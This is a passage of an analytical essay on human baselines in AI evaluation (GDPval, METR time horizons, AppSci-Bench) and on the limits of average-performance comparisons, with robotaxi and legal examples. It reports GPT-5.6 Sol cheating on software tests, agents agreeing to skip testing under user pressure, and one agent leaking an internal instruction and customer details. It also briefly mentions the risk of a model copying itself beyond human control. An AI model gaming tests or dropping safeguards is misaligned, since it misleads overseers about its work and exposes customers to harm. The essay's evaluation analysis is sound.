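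The study supports the claim from the actor trials that AMIE can take a useful history and suggest sensible diagnoses. It doesn't reproduce AMIE's advantage over physicians on nearly every measure in those trials. That advantage may have depended partly on requiring doctors to type, although the clinic study used a different version of AMIE and didn't compare its conversations with the doctors'. The clinic study's result on cost favored physicians, whereas in SDBench the agent was cheaper. The systems and measures differ, but costs calculated from a price list can't establish whether a plan is practical for a particular patient.

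A randomised trial could test the effect of AMIE's notes by giving them to staff for only half of the patients. Researchers could then compare how often patients in each group got the right diagnosis, how many unnecessary tests staff ordered and how the patients fared.

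## Professional work: human baselines for general-purpose agents

The physicians in those studies provide a baseline for one profession. Developers sell general-purpose agents for many kinds of work. Researchers can't run a clinic study for each, so they collect tasks from many jobs, have people do them, and use the results as a human baseline. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts choose between a professional's finished work and a model's. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

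### GDPval: choosing between two pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own jobs. Other experts then compare a human deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides, with an AI one and choose the better without knowing which is which.

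This is a demanding baseline because the human work comes from experienced people doing their usual job. In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching these experts in the quality of their deliverables and improving roughly linearly over time. That result is a year old, so it is a poor guide to current models.

The size of any lead depends on how the researchers count ties. If graders prefer the model's work in 30% of comparisons, prefer the human's in 50% and rate the other 20% equal, the model "wins or ties" half the time but wins outright only 30% of the time. Graders may also disagree, as the air traffic instructors did, and some may recognise a model's style in unlabelled work.

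OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, an average of five per occupation. A model that won all five comparisons in accountancy, for example, could still have a true win rate as low as 55% in that occupation. The overall score is more precise, but an employer who wants to replace an accountant needs the accountancy score.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software tasks, then estimated each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The measure doesn't require anyone to judge quality. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon doesn't refer to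 how long the model itself can keep running.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite now has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at sixteen-hour tasks.

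A model's failures lower its horizon, but METR excludes failed human attempts when calculating how long a task takes people, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If half of the engineers who try a task give up, a model that succeeds half the time is as reliable as they are, yet METR would place the task at the limit of the model's ability. When several people succeed, METR uses the geometric mean of their times. If two people take 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. Using ordinary averages throughout would lengthen the human times by about a quarter.

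Pay and experience matter more here than in most human baselines because the score is a length of time. Someone paid by the hour has little reason to hurry, and a bonus for finishing early might encourage shortcuts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the people it timed as contractors. A contractor who has never seen a program may take much longer to fix it than the engineer who maintains it. A model with a four-hour horizon in contractors' time might therefore have a one-hour horizon in the maintainer's time, and an employer considering replacing the maintainer would need the one-hour figure.

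### Five measured times out of 31

Timing professionals on long tasks is expensive because a single attempt can take several days. The original suite consisted mostly of tasks that took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The other 26 times are estimates.

Suppose METR estimates that each task in a group would take a person 16 hours, and a model completes half of them. Its horizon is about 16 hours. If people would need only 8 hours, the true horizon is 8 hours, but no one could detect the mistake from the model's results. Running the model more often would make the measured success rate more precise but wouldn't correct the estimate of task length.

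The larger suite did reduce another kind of uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But models are now reaching the limits of what the tasks can measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, while only five of the 228 tasks are that long. With so few, one broken or unusually easy task can change the result considerably. METR regards measurements in this range as unreliable.

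### How cheating changed one model's score

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. METR also calculated the results under two other ways of counting these attempts. The table gives the results, as reported by R&D World.

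| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Sol ranks below Mythos Preview under the first rule and far above it under the third. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

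A small example shows why the results come out in this order. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the evaluators discard the cheating attempts. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. It also removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

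METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible for measuring useful work, because a client gets nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests. But the resulting score doesn't distinguish cheating from honest failure. An employer would worry much more about an engineer who faked a test result than about one who admitted being stuck, and two models with the same 11-hour horizon could differ in this way. METR published the cheating finding separately from the score.

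OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the post is hardly flattering to OpenAI.

### What a human baseline should report

These problems are common in human baselines. Wei et al. (2025) reviewed published ones in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*, and a later reporting standard draws heavily on that review. The standard is McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who wrote it for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They cite Wei's work on several faults:

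- Samples are often so small that the human score is mostly noise.
- Developers report that a model beats the "human average" without defining how expert the humans were.
- Recruitment can skew the sample, for instance if all the experts come from one research group.
- Testers sometimes give people a shortened or altered version of the test to save money.

Wei and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance. For example, researchers need about 356 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Few studies that pay professionals can afford that many long tasks.

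STREAM has 28 reporting criteria, three of which cover human baselines. A report must state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It must give their results with a measure of uncertainty and disclose important differences between the human and AI tests. It must also describe how much time people had, what resources they could use and how the testers motivated them. The table applies these three criteria to METR's time horizon.

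| STREAM requirement | Why it matters for METR |
|---|---|
| Number, qualifications and recruitment | Contractors and a program's own maintainers may take very different times |
| Human results and uncertainty | METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks |
| Differences between the two tests | Models get a success rate, while people get an average time over successful attempts |
| Time limits, tools and incentives | Each can lengthen or shorten the human time on which the score depends |

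STREAM requires all of this in the developer's own report on the model, even if somebody else ran the baseline. A company that quoted a METR horizon as evidence about a dangerous capability would also need to explain the human timings, instead of referring readers to METR. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests so far, but McCaslin and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, think it would be fairly simple to extend to other fields.

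They illustrate good reporting with an invented baseline of 15 experts. Each expert earns $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and has eight hours and full internet access, but no AI tools. The experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Even with a baseline this well reported, a system that scored 70% would not clearly have beaten the experts, because 70% falls within that interval.

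### Professionals who work with AI

Banning AI tools keeps human and machine results separate, but many professionals now use these tools at work. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) let human participants use an AI assistant in *AppSci-Bench*, which tests whether a model can do the job of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses. The builder interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data, writes an agent and submits it for testing on new cases. The seven tasks include checking supplier invoices and serving airline customers.

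Two people attempted each task, with a target limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an agent that used the same model without human help. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Two people with AI | Human average | Agent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
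| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The people did better on average in four tasks and the agent in three. Across all seven, the people averaged about 0.58 and the agent 0.54, but without the invoice task both averaged about 0.51. The agent scored below the better of the two people in every task except slides. With only two people per task, the comparison depends heavily on who took part. On customer calls, for example, the agent scored well above one participant and below the other.

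The people and the agent both used Opus 4.8, so the study comes close to measuring what a person adds to the model. But the people worked in Claude Code, while the agent ran in the researchers' own software, where one part of the agent wrote instructions for another and sometimes left out details. In one attempt at the document review, the finished program never read the documents it was supposed to check. On a stricter measure that rewards consistency, Opus 4.8 working alone scored 53% on this task in Claude Code and at most 29% in the researchers' software. The people's better software might therefore account for much of their advantage in document review.

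The clearer difference was in asking questions. People discovered 83% of the requirements that the simulated user would reveal only if asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5. People typically took more than 20 turns with the user and kept asking questions as they built, while the agent tended to ask first and then build. When the researchers gave Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 all the requirements at the start, scores rose by 7 to 20 points, though the researchers didn't test whether the increase exceeded the usual variation between attempts.

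If professionals routinely use AI, a baseline of unaided people no longer describes professional practice. The insurers raised a similar objection to comparing a self-driving car with drivers of old cars. Patwardhan and colleagues use such a baseline when they consider whether models with human oversight could do GDPval's tasks more cheaply and quickly than unaided experts. An employer whose staff already use AI would need to know how much the new system improves on how they work now.

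But an assisted baseline changes whenever the assistant does. A model could match professionals in spring and fall behind the same people in autumn because they had switched to a better assistant. When both rely on the same model, the human and AI results may also share mistakes that comparing them won't reveal, as with the insulin rule and a simulator that shares its assumptions. Absolute scores can still show a problem, as in the banking task, where the averages of 0.15 and 0.09 suggest that neither side should be serving customers.

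Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think researchers should mainly evaluate people and AI working together. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI made the team perform worse because people found its mistakes harder to predict. They would keep tests of AI alone for quick screening, and accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own. This division seems reasonable because the evidence should match how people will use the system. A lawyer who checks every draft can catch some errors that nobody would catch in an agent working overnight.

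### Capability without safety

A high score on these benchmarks is evidence that a model can do professional work, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to let the model do that work, partly because the scores largely don't reflect how bad the failures are.

Suppose lawyers compare 100 contracts drafted by an agent with 100 drafted by a colleague, and prefer the agent's draft 60 times. The agent's other 40 drafts might be merely clumsy, or two of them might omit a clause that limits the client's liability, with each omission costing millions. The agent's win rate is 60% in either case. Graders could record serious errors separately, but they would need enough tasks to find the rare ones and enough time to notice a missing clause in an otherwise polished draft.

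Another weakness is that a 50% success rate is far below what most professional work requires. The table uses the earlier curve for a model with a 12-hour horizon, again with $\beta = 1$ for illustration.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 seconds |

The exact figures depend on the shape of the curve, which nobody has checked at such high success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A client might therefore reject some of the work counted as successful in a 50% horizon.

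Outcome scores also provide little evidence about whether an agent stays within its authority. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service test in which some requests break the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right result is to change nothing, so an agent can handle these requests correctly without knowing the rules. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the test's tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

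Srivastava and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour in AppSci-Bench by having the simulated business user pressure the builder. The agents resisted in 12 of the 24 cases that could be scored and gave way in the other 12. They usually held their position when the user only doubted a design, but they agreed in all six cases where the user suggested skipping the testing. One failure in the bank task involved disclosing an internal instruction and confirming account details without checking the customer's identity.

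These results don't count toward the benchmark's main score. Neither does a check of whether the finished agents kept their safeguards, such as leaving the final decision on an invoice to a person. An agent could therefore match the professionals in the earlier table while revealing a customer's details to a stranger. The human comparison covered task scores and requirements, so it doesn't show how often people would have given in to the same pressure.

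### Using capability baselines in safety decisions

The developers of these benchmarks could fairly reply that they never offered them as safety standards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. It proposes comparing AI systems with a broad sample of educated adults, but adds that this can't replace testing a system in the job it will do. McCaslin and colleagues similarly warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because a developer can report a poor test clearly.

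Developers use human baselines in safety decisions. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models partly because its time horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, was in line with the existing trend. METR was concerned that a model might automate AI research or copy itself and operate outside human control. According to McCaslin and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI treat the ability to automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk, so a safety threshold depends partly on what a human professional can do.

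Governments also rely on this kind of evidence, though less directly. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as an important part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Human experts are often the most informative comparison in these tests, because a raw score of 60% doesn't measure how much a model could help someone trying to build a weapon.

Using a capability baseline this way can be sound when the model scores low. If a model can't do the work that a dangerous plan requires, it can't carry out that plan by itself, whatever its tendencies. This argument holds only if the test brings out the model's full ability and the model remains below the human level. A high score is a reason for more safeguards, but it doesn't show whether they work or whether the model will respect them. Sol's results don't support the argument for week-long tasks,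 because a horizon somewhere between 11 and 270 hours doesn't rule out that the model can do them.

A poor human baseline also has different consequences in the two uses. If testers recruit tired, poorly paid or underqualified people, the human score will be too low. In a test for dangerous abilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary restrictions. When a company claims its agent can replace an accountant, the same mistake makes the agent look better than it is, and the accountant's clients bear the risk.

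## What equal average performance leaves unproven

Suppose that, in a fair comparison with a large sample, a learned policy makes as many serious errors as competent professionals. That average doesn't show whether the policy's errors will come all at once or whom they will hurt. It also doesn't show what else the professionals were doing to keep people safe, or whether their practice was good enough. A regulator needs to know all of this before allowing the policy to replace the professionals.

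### One mistake, 10,000 copies

Suppose 10,000 practitioners each make one decision a day, each with an independent 1% chance of error. Together they average 100 errors a day. If 10,000 copies of one policy replaced them, and all the copies erred on one day in 100 and none erred on the other 99, the average would still be 100 errors a day.

The difference appears in the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily total typically strays from its average. For $n$ decisions with error probability $p$, it is

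$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two decision-makers' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Average errors a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent practitioners) | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 100 | 995 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large. Human practitioners aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines.

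Hospitals that could treat 100 overdoses a day could not treat 10,000. Correlation also makes a test much less informative than it looks. A 100-day trial of the copied policy would include a million decisions, yet there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it would contain no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 3% after an error-free trial, because the trial sampled only 100 days. An analyst who treated the decisions as independent would apply the same rule to all million of them and wrongly conclude that the rate was at most 3 in a million.

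Waymo's cars have had faults of this kind. On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but then drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports regulators' estimate that all of them had the defect. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

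Thirteen incidents is far fewer than 3,871, because a car with the fault makes the mistake only when it reaches a closed freeway. The all-or-nothing policy is therefore an extreme case, but an event that affects every car at once can come close to it. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

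### Second opinions from the same model

Relying on copies of the same model also makes a second opinion less protective. If two doctors each independently miss a disease in 10% of patients, both miss it in 1%. If both rely on the same model, they may both miss it in 10%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore measures the probability that every decision-maker fails the same person, instead of each model's error rate.

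Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used hiring and lending as examples to show that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the danger is often exaggerated. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm.

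This reply works well for jobs but poorly for diagnosis, because when every hospital misdiagnoses one patient, other patients don't become more likely to be diagnosed correctly. Hedden and Raghavan accept that candidates would do better with a variety of algorithms if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, and diagnosis is more like that case.

A hospital that buys systems from two suppliers may still find that both fail the same patients if they build on the same underlying model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether sharing a model makes different systems fail the same people and found mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion would have to measure how often the two systems fail on the same patients.

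### What monitoring and staged release can catch

A shared fault is at least easier to repair than 10,000 separate bad habits. Waymo gave all the affected cars an interim update on the day of the San Antonio incident, tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps. No authority could correct every human driver's judgement about floods that quickly. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and remove.

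Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers can't foresee every situation on the road, so they must monitor their vehicles in service. If the risk turns out higher than they thought, developers should update the system and, in severe cases, ground the fleet.

But monitoring helps only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. A car standing in floodwater is easy to spot, but a sepsis policy that raised mortality from 20% to 22% could go unnoticed for months, because many of its patients would have died anyway.

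Staged release limits the damage from a fault that appears early. If a hospital network starts with 100 of the 10,000 copies, the worst day has 100 errors. But a four-week first stage has only about a 25% chance of including such a day, so three times out of four the network would see a perfect record and expand. The stage would have to last 298 days for a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Adding more copies wouldn't help, because they would all work correctly on the same days. Including places with different weather, patients or equipment would help if those differences trigger the fault.

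### Fewer injuries, different victims

Even if errors are spread out evenly, a policy that causes less harm in total can still cause kinds of harm that professionals seldom cause, or harm people who were previously safer. One example is San Francisco in 2023, where the fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Such incidents often occur without dangerous driving. The car may have stopped because it couldn't handle the situation, which reduces the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine.

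A comparison of crash rates would count most of these stops as successes. The risk falls on someone waiting for an ambulance, who may be nowhere near the road and gets no benefit from the taxi. Nobody has definitively shown that any of the 74 incidents injured a person, so they are evidence only of added risk. Eleven of them happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. That may partly reflect how often the fire department goes there, but the district's residents still bore more of the risk.

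A policy can also shift deaths from one group to another. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. If 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians died each year before, 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians would die afterwards. (Waymo's injury figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all point the other way.)

One could defend even this outcome, because refusing to deploy the cars would mean 50 more deaths a year. Anyone who rejects this argument has to explain why those 50 people should die. The best answer is probably that a regulator could require the manufacturer to reduce the danger to pedestrians first, perhaps with lower speeds near crossings, and still keep much of the benefit. It can do this only if it measures harm by group. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that the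 usual goal, "positive risk balance", typically means only a lower death rate than comparable human-driven vehicles. It recommends also considering injuries and whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

### Checks designed around people

Safeguards in hospitals and on roads developed in response to human mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist checks every prescription and is good at spotting common human slips, such as a misplaced decimal point. If a learned policy makes half as many errors as human prescribers but its wrong doses look plausible, the pharmacist may miss so many of them that more wrong doses reach patients.

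| | Wrong doses per 10,000 | Share the pharmacist stops | Wrong doses that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Learned policy | 100 | 50% | 50 |

On a benchmark that scored prescriptions as they were written, the policy would make half as many errors as human prescribers, but two and a half times as many wrong doses would reach patients under the policy. A policy that made more errors than people could also let fewer reach patients, if its errors were absurd enough for anyone to notice. A tester therefore has to count the errors that remain after the pharmacist's check, with the real staff and equipment in place.

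A professional may also prevent harm in ways that nobody listed as part of the job. In one incident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Most human drivers would know not to move the car until they had found the person they had just hit, but a test of collision avoidance would miss this because it would end at the impact.

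Some engineering standards also assume that a driver is present. Under ISO 26262, a road vehicle safety standard, engineers base the protection a hazard requires partly on its "controllability", or how well the people involved can avoid the harm. If a driver could easily cope with a weak brake, engineers may reasonably require less protection against that fault. Without a driver, the same fault may be much more dangerous, even if the software drives better than a person in ordinary traffic.

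Replacing people with a learned policy also removes the fallback if the policy fails. A hospital can switch off a faulty dosing policy at short notice only if it still has enough clinicians who are used to choosing doses. A comparison made while those clinicians are on the ward doesn't show what would happen after the hospital stopped employing or training them.

### When a whole profession is behind

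All these problems could arise even if professional practice were excellent. Sometimes it isn't, and negligence law has long dealt with defendants who say they did what everyone else does.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather reports that led other captains to shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but the appeal court still held the tugs responsible in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade might have been too slow to adopt new devices, and that it "may never set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages" (quoted in Whitney's course summary of the case, *The T.J. Hooper*).

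The decision was narrower than that famous sentence. Hand found no general custom about radios, because some tugs had them and others didn't. But his principle applies directly to a practitioner benchmark, since a learned policy trained on the voyages of 1928 could have matched the average captain perfectly and still sailed into the gale.

English law gives doctors more protection. In 1957 a patient named Bolam sued after he broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. The staff hadn't restrained him or warned him of the risk. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, one expert called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", while others thought the doctor had acted properly. The jury found for the hospital. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) restates the test from that case as whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible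 body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

*Bolitho*, decided in 1997, added that a court may, in a rare case, reject the professional opinion if it can't withstand logical analysis. The case concerned a boy who had trouble breathing in hospital and suffered a cardiac arrest after a doctor failed to attend. The parties disputed whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway before the arrest. An expert for the hospital said that the small risk of respiratory failure didn't justify such an invasive procedure. Timms' *Clinical Negligence* explains that the House of Lords couldn't call this view illogical, so the hospital won.

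Even the *Bolam* test protects only practice that responsible doctors would defend as proper, and doctors often fall short of that. They agree that they should wash their hands between patients, for example, but sometimes forget. A policy that matches hospital records therefore matches what clinicians did, including lapses they would not defend.

A policy can also match average practice by doing something nobody would defend. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital give no drug in some situation and the other half give 10 units, each for good reasons. A policy that learned to give the average of 5 units would be close to every doctor's practice, but that dose might be too small to work and still large enough to cause side effects.

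Some decisions belong to patients rather than to the profession. The UK Supreme Court explains that, since its 2015 decision in *Montgomery*, the *Bolam* test has not governed what doctors must tell patients about the risks of treatment, because patients have a right to decide which risks to run. The reward that a learned policy maximises can determine that choice for them. For example, an insulin policy may allow more episodes of low glucose in return for a better average. Some patients would refuse that trade-off, and the policy's agreement with most clinicians would not show that it was right.

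### The case for the benchmark

A defender of the benchmark could accept all of this and still think the benchmark is the best test available. Human professionals also make unfamiliar mistakes, share bad habits and harm some groups more than others. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make every type of mistake on their list. If regulators demanded proof that a policy had none of these faults, they would approve no policies, and patients and passengers would still depend on professionals who have the same faults.

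Professional custom also usually deserves respect. Hand himself wrote that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence". Experienced people know things that nobody has written down, and a policy's departure from their practice is more likely to be an error than an improvement. An outsider can also audit a comparison with professionals by checking who they were, asking for the data and recalculating the result. Nobody could test a stricter-sounding target, such as one death per 100 million decisions, before deployment.

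The strongest argument is that delay leads to deaths. Bragg and Habli point out that excessive safety constraints can make a system less safe overall. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 1,000 people a year. An automated fleet that replaced them all would probably kill 800, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault and would kill 3,000.

| Decision for one year | Deaths without the fault | Deaths with the fault | Average |
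|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replace a tenth of them | 980 | 1,200 | 991 |
| Replace them all | 800 | 3,000 | 910 |

Replacing all drivers at once saves the most lives on average, but it also carries a 5% chance of 2,000 extra deaths, compared with 200 if the fleet replaces only a tenth of drivers.

How much that matters depends on how quickly someone would notice the fault. If engineers found it within a month and withdrew the cars, full replacement would cause about 167 extra deaths, fewer than the 200 it would prevent in a good year. The argument against delay is therefore fairly strong for robotaxis, because their crashes are visible and their owner can update them in a day. It is much weaker for a sepsis policy, because the deaths it caused would look like ordinary sepsis deaths.

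### The comparison in a safety case

Developers usually combine these considerations in a safety case, which the UN rules also require. It starts with a claim that the system is acceptably safe, divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. In Bragg and Habli's outline for reinforcement learning, for example, the developer must argue that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change its behaviour without creating new hazards, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. The San Francisco incidents show why the last claim needs its own evidence, since a stopped car isn't safe if it is blocking a fire engine.

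Koopman and Widen want developers to treat safety as a set of constraints instead of a single total to minimise. One constraint can be lower overall risk than human drivers, alongside limits on particular risks and on patterns of harm. The table shows how a comparison with professionals might fit into a safety case of this kind.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| The policy causes no more harm overall than competent professionals | Outcome rates or a non-inferiority trial | It is the main evidence |
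| No group faces much greater risk | Outcomes for each group | Helps if each group is large enough |
| Someone will stop a shared fault before it harms many people | Staged release, detection times and shutdown drills | Very little |
| The remaining staff and equipment catch the policy's errors | A trial of the whole system | Helps only if the test included them |
| The practice used as the benchmark is itself sound | Randomised trials and accident investigations | Nothing |

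A developer could satisfy the first claim by a wide margin and still fail the third. Under the constraint approach, saving more lives on average would not make up for having no way to shut the system down. That seems right for shutdown, which is fairly easy to provide. It is harder to defend for every possible constraint, because a long enough list would block systems that save lives. Regulators should therefore keep the list short and settle it before they see any product's results.

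The safety case also has a weakness, because the developer usually writes it. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, lets whoever writes the case define "safe". An independent assessor needs to challenge the choice of claims as well as the evidence for them.

American regulators already look beyond average performance in defect cases. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA has historically looked for specific faults linked to a pattern of losses, without weighing whether the vehicle is safer than human drivers overall. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported the flood recall alongside Waymo's claim to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The San Antonio car was empty and nobody was hurt, so the incident barely affected that comparison. But it disproved the claim that the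 cars would stay out of water they couldn't cross, and Waymo had to restrict where they drove in heavy rain while it worked on a permanent fix.
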